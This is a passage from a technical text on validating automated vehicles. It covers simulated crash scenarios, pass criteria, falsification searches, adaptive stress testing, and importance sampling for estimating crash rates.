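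Generative models can write scenarios quickly. Chandra Shekar and Arab used a language model to write the code for their simulated tests, and reported producing 1,000 scenarios in 2.3 hours, compared with 45 hours by hand. In a check of 200 scenarios, 94.2% of the code ran without syntax errors and 91.5% matched the intended description. Any of the other 8.5% that run without an error message can enter the results as tests of the wrong situation. The published results need checking too, because one row of the summary table records a collision in which the car and the pedestrian were never closer than 30 m. A language model also has no reliable information about how often a situation occurs on a given street.

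Combining these sources fills only some of their gaps. Experts can add near misses that police records leave out, and logs can supply realistic speeds for the experts' scenarios. But no source includes a situation that nobody has imagined, recorded or written about.

### Putting the system into real fatal crashes

In the Chandler study, mentioned in the section on road miles, Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 as concrete scenarios. This produced 91 simulations, because in some crashes Waymo's driving system could replace either of two vehicles. The system replaced the vehicle that had started the conflict in 52 simulations and the one that had to respond in the other 39.

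The system avoided all 52 crashes in the first group, partly because many such crashes begin with a driver who speeds or runs a red light, and software that obeys the rules does neither. The 39 responding cases are a harder test. The system avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle struck it from behind and the outcome did not change.

These results are good evidence that the system would have prevented many of the fatal crashes in Chandler. They do not show whether the system would cause crashes that human drivers would avoid, because the sample contains only crashes involving human drivers. Waymo also ran the study itself, and a reconstruction has to fill in details the police did not record, such as exactly when a pedestrian became visible.

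### What counts as a pass

In the Chandler study, "avoided" meant that no collision took place. This is the simplest pass/fail criterion, but no car travelling at normal speed can always meet it.

A tester can instead fail the car only for *avoidable* collisions. The tester must then decide what the car could have done differently. If the tester considers only braking after the child appears, a car that brakes as hard and as early as it can will always pass, however fast it arrived. If the tester also considers the approach speed, almost every collision becomes avoidable, because the car could nearly always have stopped from some lower speed. The criterion therefore needs to set the lowest approach speed that a tester may reasonably demand.

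Another option is to compare the car with a *reference driver*, a model of how a good human driver would respond in the same scenario. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains one for vehicles that cut in. Once the other vehicle has visibly begun to leave its lane, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The automated system must avoid any collision that this driver would avoid, and other collisions count as unpreventable.

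Fixed response delays are easy to audit, but people respond sooner to some events than to others. In Waymo's model of an attentive human, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), the response time depends on how quickly the situation departs from what the driver expected. The model responds faster to a child who darts out than to a car that drifts across a lane marking. Waymo also put the model in the responding vehicle in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler. It avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's system avoided 75%.

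The table applies these criteria to two collisions. In the first, the car arrives at 25 mph, the child appears 10 m ahead, and the car hits her at 18 mph. In the second, the car arrives at 17 mph, the child appears 6 m ahead, and the car hits her at 12 mph. Both cars react in 0.5 seconds. The reference driver uses the delays from Regulation 157. Regulators chose those delays for motorways, not for children, so the comparison is only illustrative.

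| The car passes if there is | 25 mph, child at 10 m | 17 mph, child at 6 m |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | Fail | Fail |
| No collision that its best braking would have avoided | Pass | Pass |
| No collision that it would have avoided by arriving at 15 mph | Fail | Pass |
| No harder impact than a reference driver arriving at the same speed | Pass | Pass |
| No harder impact than a reference driver arriving at 17 mph | Fail | Pass |

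In the first collision, a reference driver who also arrived at 25 mph would travel 12.9 m before braking, and so would hit the child at full speed. The automated car looks good compared with that driver. But a reference driver who arrived at 17 mph would hit her at just under 17 mph, and compared with that driver, the same automated car fails by about 1 mph. The verdict changes only because the tester gave the reference driver a different speed.

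In the Santa Monica collision, Waymo estimated that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, while its own car did so at under 6 mph. The car easily passes a test that compares it with that human, but it fails a rule that allows no collisions. An assessor who also wanted to judge the approach speed would need a reference driver that chooses its speed before the child comes into view.

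## Searching simulations for failures

The simplest way to choose concrete scenarios from a logical one is to pick them at random, but this works poorly when failures are rare. If one concrete scenario in a million ends in a crash, a tester needs about 700,000 random runs for a 50% chance of seeing a crash. *Falsification* is an automated search for a concrete scenario in which the system breaks a stated requirement. It uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one, so it can often find a failure much sooner.

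*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats falsification as an optimisation problem. The tester defines a score that falls as a run becomes more dangerous, and an algorithm looks for the scenario with the lowest score. The algorithm only has to run the simulator and read the result, without knowing how the car's software works. The method therefore suits large neural networks, which are usually too complex to analyse directly.

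### Turning a requirement into a score

Many falsification tools accept requirements in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. A formula starts with inequalities and joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with time operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). The requirement "always keep at least 1 m from the child" becomes

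*□ (d − 1 ≥ 0)*

where *d* is the distance in metres between the car and the child. Each part of a formula has a matching piece of arithmetic. The score of the inequality is its left-hand side, *d* − 1. "Always" takes the lowest value during the run, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. The *robustness score* of this requirement is therefore

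*ρ = the minimum over time of (d − 1)*

The score is positive if the car met the requirement and negative if not, and its size is the margin in metres.

Suppose the child steps out 10 m ahead and freezes in the car's path. As before, the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² (all numbers are illustrative). At 17 mph it stops 2.07 m from her and scores +1.07. At 18 mph it stops 1.35 m away and scores +0.35. Both runs pass, so a tester who recorded only passes and failures would not know which speed to try next. But the score fell by 0.72 when the speed rose by 1 mph, and a straight line through the two points reaches zero at about 18.5 mph. A third run at that speed ends 0.98 m from the child and scores −0.02, which breaks the requirement.

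Real scores are rarely this smooth. The software may switch from braking to swerving at some speed, and the score can then rise before it falls further. A search that only moves to lower scores would stop at the first low point, even if no failure occurred there.

Mixed units cause another difficulty. To excuse a car that has already stopped when the child walks into it, a tester might require the car always to be either at least 1 m away or stationary. The score then compares metres with metres per second. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead would not affect which runs fail, but it would change their scores and could send the search somewhere else. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes two remedies. The tester can rescale the quantities, if their ranges are known, or score each one separately and let an algorithm decide which to minimise next.

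### Choosing the next run

With one parameter, a straight line was enough. A scenario with a dozen parameters needs a better method, and *Bayesian optimisation* is a common choice when each simulation is slow:

1. Run a few scenarios spread across the ranges and record their scores.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried scenario and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
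3. Run the scenario that looks most promising when both the prediction and the uncertainty count.
4. Add the result to the model and repeat until a score falls below zero or the budget runs out.

One rule for the third step ranks scenarios by the predicted score minus two standard deviations, lowest first. If the model predicts 0.5 for one scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.0 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the results are 0.3 and −0.2. The search therefore runs the second scenario, although its predicted score is safer. The usual model, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many parameters or many thousands of runs.

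An *evolutionary algorithm* works on a population of scenarios. It keeps those with low scores, combines pairs of them and makes random changes. If one scenario has a car at 24 mph and a child 20 m away, and another has a car at 18 mph and a child 8 m away, combining them might produce a scenario with the faster car and the closer child. The method can handle numbers, such as speed, together with categories, such as type of weather, but it is not guaranteed to find the worst scenario.

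The *cross-entropy method* replaces the population with a probability distribution. A tester might draw 100 scenarios, keep the ten with the lowest scores, fit the distribution to those ten and draw again. If speed averages 20 mph across the first batch and 23 mph across those ten, the next batch will centre on 23 mph. Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth, instead of only the failures, lets the search make progress when the first batch contains no failures. Engineers also use this method to estimate crash rates, as the next section explains.

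All three become harder to use when the environment can change its behaviour during a run. If the child can choose a new acceleration in two directions ten times a second, a ten-second run has 200 parameters.

### Treating the street as an opponent

*Adaptive stress testing* handles such runs one moment at a time. It treats everything around the car as an agent trying to cause a crash, and trains that agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) applied the method to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

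At each step of the crossing experiment, the agent chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how large the errors are in the car's measurements of them. The simulator then moves everything forward, and the car responds. The agent receives a penalty that grows with how unusual its choices were. If a collision occurs, the run ends without a further penalty. If time runs out first, the agent loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The distance penalty guides the agent in early, unsuccessful runs, much as a robustness score would.

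The penalties for unusual choices are meant to lead the agent to *likely* failures. In the general form of the method, the agent's reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of its choice. Adding these logarithms gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the crash sequence with the highest total is also the most probable.

Koren and colleagues used a simpler penalty, log(1 + *M*), where *M* measures how far a choice lies from the expected one, roughly in standard deviations. This can change which failure looks most likely. One change of ten standard deviations has a penalty of 2.4, while three changes of two standard deviations have a total penalty of 3.3, so the penalty steers the agent toward the single large change. That change is far less probable than the three smaller ones under the normal distribution that the experiment assumes for pedestrians. A tester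 should therefore check which probability model and penalty produced a "most likely" failure.

The car in this experiment used a simple driving model that aimed for 25 mph and ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. Koren and colleagues compared two ways of training the agent in three versions of the scenario, and both methods found collisions in all three. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the agent's moves, needed 0.8 to 1 million simulation steps per version. Tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves, needed between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion. Koren and colleagues report that the neural network needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search, which is true in two versions, but in the third it needed 43% as many. They did not compare either method with random search, so the experiment does not show how much better than chance either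 one is.

In one version, the pedestrian walked steadily from the kerb into the road, and the car hit them because it began to respond only once they had left the kerb. An engineer could fix that flaw. In the other two versions the pedestrian was to blame, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the designer could learn nothing useful from those collisions.

Their neural network also needed access to the simulator's internal state and retraining for each new starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents a version that avoids both problems. Lee's work includes an extension that compares two systems by looking for situations where one fails and the other does not. A developer could use it before releasing new software to look for failures that the old version did not have.

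### Which method, and which tool

The survey by Corso and colleagues compares the methods by what they need from the simulator and where they perform poorly. It includes a third family, path planning, which saves partial runs as branches of a tree and extends them towards situations the search has not yet reached.

| Family | What the simulator must offer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
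| Optimisation, such as Bayesian or evolutionary search | A score at the end of each run | Works with almost any simulator | The space to search grows exponentially with the length of the run |
| Path planning | Its internal state, and a way to restart or exactly replay part of a run | Reuses partial runs and helps to measure coverage | Copes badly with randomness in the simulator |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to reset and step forward, and usually its internal state | Handles long runs and randomness | May need many runs and delicate training |

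The two standard academic tools, S-TaLiRo and Breach, are free toolboxes for MATLAB, a programming environment common in engineering. Each takes a requirement in temporal logic and either a MATLAB function or a model built in Simulink, MATLAB's companion program. The tool turns the requirement into a robustness score and minimises it with an algorithm the user chooses. S-TaLiRo also offers uniform random sampling as a baseline. VerifAI, a Python toolkit from the research group behind Scenic, takes a description of the possible scenes, which can be a Scenic program, a connection to a simulator, and either a temporal-logic requirement or a scoring function.

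Cameras make the search much harder, because every pixel is another input. The survey describes a way to narrow it down. The tester runs the search once with an imaginary detector that is always right and again with one that performs as badly as possible. The outcome depends on the detector only in scenarios that are safe with the first and dangerous with the second. If the child appears 10 m ahead, a car at 17 mph stops with the perfect detector and hits her with the bad one, so it is worth searching for images of her that the real detector misses. At 25 mph the car hits her with either detector, because it is going too fast to stop in time.

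### Searching a full driving system

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planner in Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. The planner picks the car's path and speed. They first read its code to find out how it switches between situations, such as following a lane and turning at a traffic light. They then combined 30 of the 80 possible switches with various movements of one other vehicle, which gave 712 starting scenarios. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the other vehicle's position, movement and initial speed.

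In 20,635 tests, Kim and colleagues found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour, which they traced to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. They patched four of the causes, and those problems then disappeared without apparent side effects.

One of the 15 causes involved a stopped vehicle. The software detected it reliably from about 20 m away, and the automated vehicle needed around 6.5 m to stop at its maximum braking rate. They still collided because the part of the planner that smooths the path for passenger comfort prevented full braking. Testing only the sensors and the brakes would not have revealed this problem.

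In at least 407 of the 520 cases, the car did not crash but stopped and failed to move off again, or did not complete a task such as an emergency stop. A search for collisions alone would have missed these cases, but Kim and colleagues also checked separately for immobility and failed tasks.

*SafePlanner* compares its method with random testing over nine hours. Random testing found four distinct bugs, all in the first three hours, while the full method found ten. Removing either the scenarios based on the code or the evolutionary algorithm reduced the number of bugs found by 30%. This supports guided search, but the counts are small, and Kim and colleagues report only one count for each method, so luck may explain part of the difference. Some of the advantage came from reading the code, which an outside assessor may not be able to do.

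### Crashes that teach nothing

A search algorithm will return any scenario that lowers the score, whether or not an engineer can learn from it. If a tester lets it control a pedestrian, the easiest way to cause a collision may be to make the pedestrian walk into the car.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. All 25 failures from their first search were of one unavoidable type, in which the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to it.

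To get more variety, they gave the agent a larger reward when the paths in a new failure differed more from those in earlier ones. With the same number of search iterations, it again found 25 failures. In four, the leading car did not brake enough for a pedestrian, and in six, the second car came too close to the first. The other 15 were still caused by pedestrians, so the larger reward only partly solved the lack of variety. Grouping failures by cause, as in the Apollo study, also keeps testers from counting repeats of the same failure as separate discoveries. After fixing one cause, engineers can search again for others that it may have hidden.

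In a separate experiment, Corso, Du and colleagues counted only collisions in which the car had broken rules about safe distances and braking. The search then found failures such as a car that, because of errors in its sensor readings, never stopped for a pedestrian in front of it. They left combining the two remedies for later work.

A tester can also use a reference driver, like those in the previous section, to decide which crashes count as failures. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a program to steer another vehicle into conflict with a car running a research planner. After each crash, they kept the other vehicle's path fixed and replaced the tested car's response with that of a careful-driver model from UN Regulation 157. They held the tested car responsible only if the careful driver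 would have avoided the crash.

By this standard, the tested car was responsible for 88.7% of the crashes their method produced, compared with 7.3%, 21.1% and 44.8% for three other methods. The figure depends on the choice of reference driver. A Japanese model of a careful driver would have avoided 79.7% of the crashes, and a third model 97.1%. All three driver models would have avoided 73.8%, which is the safest figure to quote.

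These percentages describe the quality of the crashes, not how many different flaws the method found. Xiao and colleagues compare it with other guided methods, not with random search. Their reference drivers can only brake, so the method may count a crash as unavoidable when a human would have avoided it by steering. This may partly explain why the share fell to 57.5% at German roundabouts. The study also includes no pedestrians, so it doesn't address what a car should be expected to do when a child steps out from behind a van.

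### Crashes that could not happen

Some searches return movements that no real vehicle or person could make. Xiao and colleagues checked the attacking vehicle against limits on acceleration and on how abruptly acceleration can change. The vehicle exceeded a limit in 0.04% of time steps on average with their method, compared with 13% to 73% for the three other methods. Hard limits like these are easy to apply, but they do not exclude behaviour that is absurd yet physically possible, such as a pedestrian zigzagging towards the bumper. Testers can discourage such behaviour by penalising improbable movements.

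Those penalties depend on a model of how people move. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians walk at about 1.5 m/s and, on average, hold their course. Under that model, a child suddenly sprinting is extremely unlikely, so the search avoids that case, even though drivers near schools have to expect it. The model therefore needs to reflect the people on the street where the car will drive and describe children separately.

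A failure can also come from an error in the simulator. Suppose a scenario places the child so close to a parked car that their outlines overlap, and the simulator corrects the overlap by throwing her into the road at 20 m/s. Random testing might rarely produce this overlap, but a search will keep returning to it because it reliably causes a collision.

It is sometimes less clear whether the simulator caused a failure. In one of the Apollo failures, the software allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were no more than 3.8 m apart. On the test map they were 3.88 m apart, so the car got stuck and could not reach its destination. Kim and colleagues classify this as a configuration error in the software, and a patch fixed it. But they explain that engineers usually convert such maps from the simulator's own maps, and that the conversion can lose information. An engineer would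 need to check real maps to know how often the car would get stuck on the road.

Testers can check whether simulated failures are realistic by watching a replay of each one, discarding those that depend on an obvious simulator fault, and repeating the rest in another simulator or on a test track.

### Hazards that the score misses

A badly designed score can lead a search away from danger. In the example, the distance to the child cannot fall below zero, so every collision scores −1. A car at 21 mph hits her at about 8 mph, and a car at 25 mph hits her at about 18 mph, but the search does not favor the faster impact. To find the worst collisions, a tester has to include impact speed in the score.

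The Apollo search used the average distance between the two vehicles as part of its score. If the vehicles stay 10 m apart for a 20-second run, the average is 10 m. If they are 30 m apart for 19 seconds and half a metre apart for one, the average is about 28.5 m. The first run therefore looks more dangerous, although the second contains the near miss. The minimum distance, which the "always" operator uses, correctly ranks the second run as more dangerous. Kim and colleagues used the score only to guide the search and identified failures with separate checks, so a misleading average could lead them to miss failures but could not cause a crash to be counted as a pass.

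No single score covers every hazard. A car that brakes needlessly, for example, would score well on its distance to the child. Testers therefore need several requirements, each with its own search, and the list should come from the hazard analysis.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

If a car passes all 20,000 scenarios in a search, this proves only that it passed those scenarios in that simulator. It may still fail in scenarios the search never reached. The Apollo tests, for example, never activated the stage in which the car creeps forward before turning right, because the car was always moving too fast when that stage should have begun.

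If a guided search finds no failures in 20,000 runs, the tester can't use the rule of three to conclude that fewer than 3 scenarios in 20,000 would fail. The rule requires scenarios drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and its limit applies only to that distribution. A guided search chooses each run based on earlier ones, so its runs are neither independent nor typical. A tester who wants a statistical limit should reserve some runs for scenarios drawn at random.

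The choice of formula also matters. Corso and colleagues give a general-purpose bound, Hoeffding's inequality, for the case in which *N* random runs produce no failures:

*Pr(failure probability ≥ p₀) ≤ 2e^(−2Np₀²)*

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one scenario in 1,000 fails, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.8 million runs. The rule of three requires 3,000, provided none of them fails. Hoeffding's inequality works for any number of failures, and because of this generality it requires far more runs than necessary when failures are rare.

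A guided search that finds no failures can still be good evidence if the tester knows how well the search performs. The tester can check this by running it on an older version of the software with known faults. A clean result on the new version deserves some weight if the search finds nine out of ten of those faults, at least for faults of a similar kind, but very little if it finds only two. The tester should also report which parts of the parameter ranges and of the code the search covered.

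A search that finds no failures would prove that the simulated car has none in the scenarios being searched if either of two conditions holds. The simpler condition is that the list of scenarios is finite, like the 144 combinations of car speed, distance and walking speed in the previous section. If the simulator always gives the same result for the same inputs, running all 144 shows whether the car fails in any of them, but not whether it fails at values in between.

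The second condition is a known limit on how quickly the score can change. Suppose an engineer can show that it never changes by more than *L* for each unit of change in a parameter. Let *m* be the lowest score in the tests, and let *r* be the greatest distance from any untested value to the nearest tested one. Then no scenario in the range can score below

*m − L·r*

If this number is positive, the car meets the requirement everywhere in the range, including at values that nobody tested.

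For the child who freezes 10 m ahead, and car speeds from 15 to 18 mph, the stopping-distance formula gives an *L* of 0.74 m per mph. Tests at 15, 16, 17 and 18 mph all pass, with a lowest score of 0.35 m. An untested speed is at most 0.5 mph from a tested one, so its score could be up to 0.37 m lower, which makes the guaranteed minimum 0.35 − 0.37 = −0.02 m. The four tests therefore do not quite prove that the car passes at every speed in the range. Seven tests spaced 0.5 mph apart do prove it, with a guaranteed margin of 0.17 m.

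The number of runs multiplies with each added parameter, as it does with combinations of ODD attributes. A greater difficulty is that driving software often has no limit *L*. Apollo would change lanes when the lane centres were 3.79 m apart but not when they were 3.81 m apart, and using smaller steps between tests doesn't remove this jump in behaviour. The output of a neural network that detects pedestrians can also jump when the child's coat becomes slightly darker. Even where an engineer can establish *L*, the proof covers only what the scenario's parameters describe.

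## Estimating a crash rate from simulated failures

A search can produce hundreds of simulated failures without showing how often the car will fail on the road. In the Apollo tests, for example, 2.5% of the runs were hazardous, but the search was designed to favour dangerous scenarios. To turn failures into a rate, an assessor also needs the *exposure distribution*, which describes how often each situation occurs in real driving.

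Suppose a car has two flaws (the numbers are illustrative). It fails half the time when a trailer overturns in front of it, which happens in one scenario per billion. It also fails once in 1,000 times when a cyclist swings out around a parked car, which happens in one scenario per hundred. The trailer looks like the worse flaw in a test report, but the cyclist flaw causes 20,000 times as many failures. In general, if *eᵢ* is the share of real scenarios that are of kind *i*, and *fᵢ* is the probability that the car fails in one of them, the probability of failure per random scenario is

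*θ = e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + e₃f₃ + …*

Multiplying *θ* by the number of scenarios per mile gives a rate per mile.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) base their critique of current practice on the failure rate. They cite E. Adams's study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. A team could fix hundreds of such faults and barely change the failure rate.

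### Testing dangerous cases more often

In plain simulation, the tester draws scenarios from the exposure distribution and counts the failures. After *N* runs, the relative standard error of the estimate is

*√((1 − θ) / (Nθ))*

so reaching a relative error of *ε* takes about 1/(*θε²*) runs. For a failure probability of one in a million and an error of 10%, that is 100 million runs, of which about 100 end in failure.

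*Importance sampling* can reduce this number enormously. The tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, called the *proposal*, in which dangerous cases are more common, and then weights each failure to correct for the change. Let *p(x)* be the probability of scenario *x* in real driving, *q(x)* its probability under the proposal, and *I(x)* equal 1 if the car fails and 0 if it does not. Then

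*θ = Σ I(x)·p(x) = Σ I(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·q(x)*

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from *q*, so the tester can estimate it from *N* such runs:

*θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ)·w(xᵢ)*, with *w(x) = p(x)/q(x)*

The proposal distribution must give some probability to every scenario that can occur and in which the car can fail, because weighting the samples cannot account for a failure that the tester never draws.

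Suppose that on the street with the hidden child, a child appears less than 10 m ahead on one pass in 10,000, and the tester raises this to one pass in two (again, the numbers are illustrative). A run with a close child has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and any other run has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or almost 2. Of 1,000 runs, 500 have a close child, and the car hits the child in 50 of them. The other 500 runs have no failures. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one failure per 100,000 passes. Without the weights, it would be one failure per 20 passes.

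The usual formula gives this estimate a misleadingly small standard error of 14%. If one of the 500 ordinary runs had failed, its weight of 2 would have raised the estimate about 200-fold. By the rule of three, 500 runs without a failure cannot exclude a failure probability of 0.6% in ordinary passes, which make up nearly all driving. The tester therefore needs other evidence that the car is reliable in the cases with large weights.

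An ideal proposal makes failures more common but keeps them in the same proportions as in real driving, so every failure has the same weight. If the true failure probability is one in a million and the car fails in 10% of runs, each failure has a weight of 0.00001. The relative standard error is then √(0.9/(0.1*N*)), and the tester needs 900 runs for an error of 10%, instead of 100 million. If the proposal drew only failures, a single run would give the exact answer. But O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that the tester would already have to know the failure probability to construct such a proposal.

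Good proposals are especially hard to find for long scenarios, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. A run with 100 steps has a weight of about 14,000 if each step has a weight of 1.1, and about 0.00003 if each step has a weight of 0.9. Small changes at every step can therefore leave the estimate dependent on a few runs.

### Learning which cases to draw

O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method from the previous section to learn a proposal distribution. They simulated six vehicles, including the one under test, on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They built the exposure distribution by training neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on that road and choosing plausible distributions for the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold, whoever was at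 fault. This measure suits the rate claim, unlike the careful-driver test used by Xiao and colleagues, but it is less useful for deciding what to fix.

The learned proposal boxed in the tested car and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster. O'Kelly and colleagues report that it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For a car that relied mainly on a laser scanner, they compared 100,000 weighted runs with 1.3 million plain ones. At the strictest threshold, the estimates agreed within their errors, with 19.8 ± 8.9 dangerous events per million from the weighted runs and 12.4 ± 3.1 from the plain runs. At one looser threshold, the estimates were 1,080 ± 95 and 1,330 ± 32, about 2.5 standard errors apart. Across the two driving systems in the study, the weighted estimate was lower at seven of the eight thresholds. A proposal that rarely reaches some kinds of failure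 would produce this pattern, but the thresholds count some of the same events, so chance may also explain it.

The speed-up is smaller if the tester counts the runs spent on learning. At the strictest threshold, the 100,000 weighted runs were about as precise as 250,000 plain runs, but learning the proposal had taken another 500,000. The method did save runs for a second, camera-based system, where 20,000 learning runs and 50,000 weighted runs matched the precision of roughly 180,000 plain runs or more.

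Rare failures also make the proposal hard to learn. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "curse of rarity". One simulated car in the study crashed only once in about 6 million drives of 400 m. Almost no moment of such driving gives useful information to an agent learning to cause crashes, and noise from the other moments hides the few that matter, so collecting more data adds mostly noise. The agent also has a vast number of possible manoeuvres to try, because it can control several vehicles many times a second. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) treats the same problem as a general obstacle to making automated vehicles safe with deep learning.

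Feng and colleagues respond with *dense reinforcement learning*. They remove the moments when no crash could happen soon, join the rest together, and train the agent only on those. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. An agent trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

To estimate a crash rate, Feng and colleagues let the surrounding vehicles follow a model of normal traffic most of the time. At selected moments, the agent makes one of these vehicles perform a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability the agent has learned. All other steps keep a weight of 1, which limits the problems caused by multiplying many weights. The agent's reward depends on how much the crashes contribute to the variance of the estimate, so it learns to make the estimate precise instead of causing as many crashes as possible.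 When they collected training data using the agent's own changing behaviour, crashes became more frequent but the final estimate was too low. They avoided this by using a fixed behaviour to collect the data.

They then compared how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Plain testing | Accelerated testing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
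| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 |

These counts do not include the driving used to train the agent. But Feng and colleagues reused one trained agent on a second driving model without retraining it, and still needed about a thousand times fewer tests. A developer could therefore train one agent and use it to test several systems.

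For the two-lane highway, they checked the result against 234 million plain runs. The car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated runs, about 20,000 times as often as in the plain ones. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the crash rate, the types of crash and their severity, within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the weighting works even for very rare crashes. However, the plain runs contained only about 37 crashes, so a 25% error in the overall rate could easily go unnoticed, as could a larger one for a single type of crash. The proposal was also far from ideal. With equal weights for all crashes, about 9,300 accelerated runs would have been enough, instead of 91,000.

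In the track tests, a real Lincoln with open-source driving software drove among virtual vehicles. Nobody can repeat a track test 25 million times, so the plain-testing figures for the tracks have to be calculated. Unlike the speed-up on the simulated highway, the much larger speed-ups on the tracks have not been checked directly.

### A precise answer for the wrong traffic

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning they have the same expected value as estimates from plain testing in their model of traffic. If the model is wrong, both methods converge on the same wrong number. On the child's street, the estimate of one failure per 100,000 passes was based on a close child appearing on one pass in 10,000. If close children are twice as common, the true figure is one failure per 50,000 passes. Running a hundred times as many simulations would shrink the error bars tenfold,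 but the estimate would still be half the true value.

Assuming that conditions are independent can cause larger errors. Suppose a child steps out on one pass in 1,000 and the sun is low on one pass in 20. A tester who treats the two as independent would expect both on one pass in 20,000. But if children mostly step out on the way to and from school, and the sun is low half the times a child steps out, both occur on one pass in 2,000. A car that fails only when both occur would then crash ten times as often as predicted.

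The tester has to learn these frequencies from traffic data, which also contain few rare events. Measuring a frequency of one in 10,000 to within 10% takes about 100 occurrences, or about a million observed passes. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) note in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that the available recordings often contain only typical behaviour. They fill the gap with a model based on bounded rationality, the theory that people make reasonable but imperfect decisions with limited time and information. The model can assign a probability to behaviour missing from the recordings, but the estimated crash rate then depends on the theory as well as the data.

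O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their crash probability is meaningful only to the extent that the exposure distribution can be estimated, and that their highway recordings do not show how people behave around automated vehicles. If drivers cut in more often ahead of a cautious car, the car's behaviour changes its exposure. Roadworks and new roads also change exposure, so an estimate can become outdated even if the software stays the same.

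A simulated crash rate can also look reassuring because the simulation covers so few driving conditions. The first driving model tested by Feng and colleagues had about 0.6 crashes per million miles on a simulated two-lane highway, about a third of the US human rate of 1.9. But the human rate includes crashes at junctions, in snow and with pedestrians, whereas the simulated highway contained only other vehicles. Feng and colleagues say they concentrated on road layout and moving objects, and that extending the simulation to weather would require much more data.

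Importance sampling lets the tester examine this uncertainty without running new simulations. As long as the proposal covered the relevant cases well, the tester can recalculate the weights for a different exposure distribution and apply them to the same runs. An assessor can therefore ask for the crash rate under several plausible distributions, for example with twice as many children, or with most of the children appearing in low sun. If the car meets its target only under the most favourable distribution, the tester needs better traffic data more than additional simulations.

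An error in the exposure distribution also matters less when a developer compares two versions of the software. Suppose the old version hits 10% of children who step out close to the car, the new one hits 5%, and neither fails in any other situation. The new version then has half the crash rate, no matter how often children step out. The comparison is less reliable when the versions fail in different situations, because their relative safety then depends on how often each situation occurs.

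### When the simulator is wrong

Even with a perfect exposure distribution, the estimated crash rate will be wrong if the simulated car passes where the real one would fail. Zhao and colleagues (2025) divide the gap between a simulated estimate and a real one into three parts: sampling error in the simulation, sampling error in the real tests, and the simulator's own bias. More testing reduces both sampling errors, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

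One proposed test of a simulator is whether its near-miss rate is likely to be within a chosen tolerance of the rate on the road. In an invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator needs at least a 95% probability that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points. Allowing for chance, the probability is 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91%, which is still too low. After the tester improves the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes.

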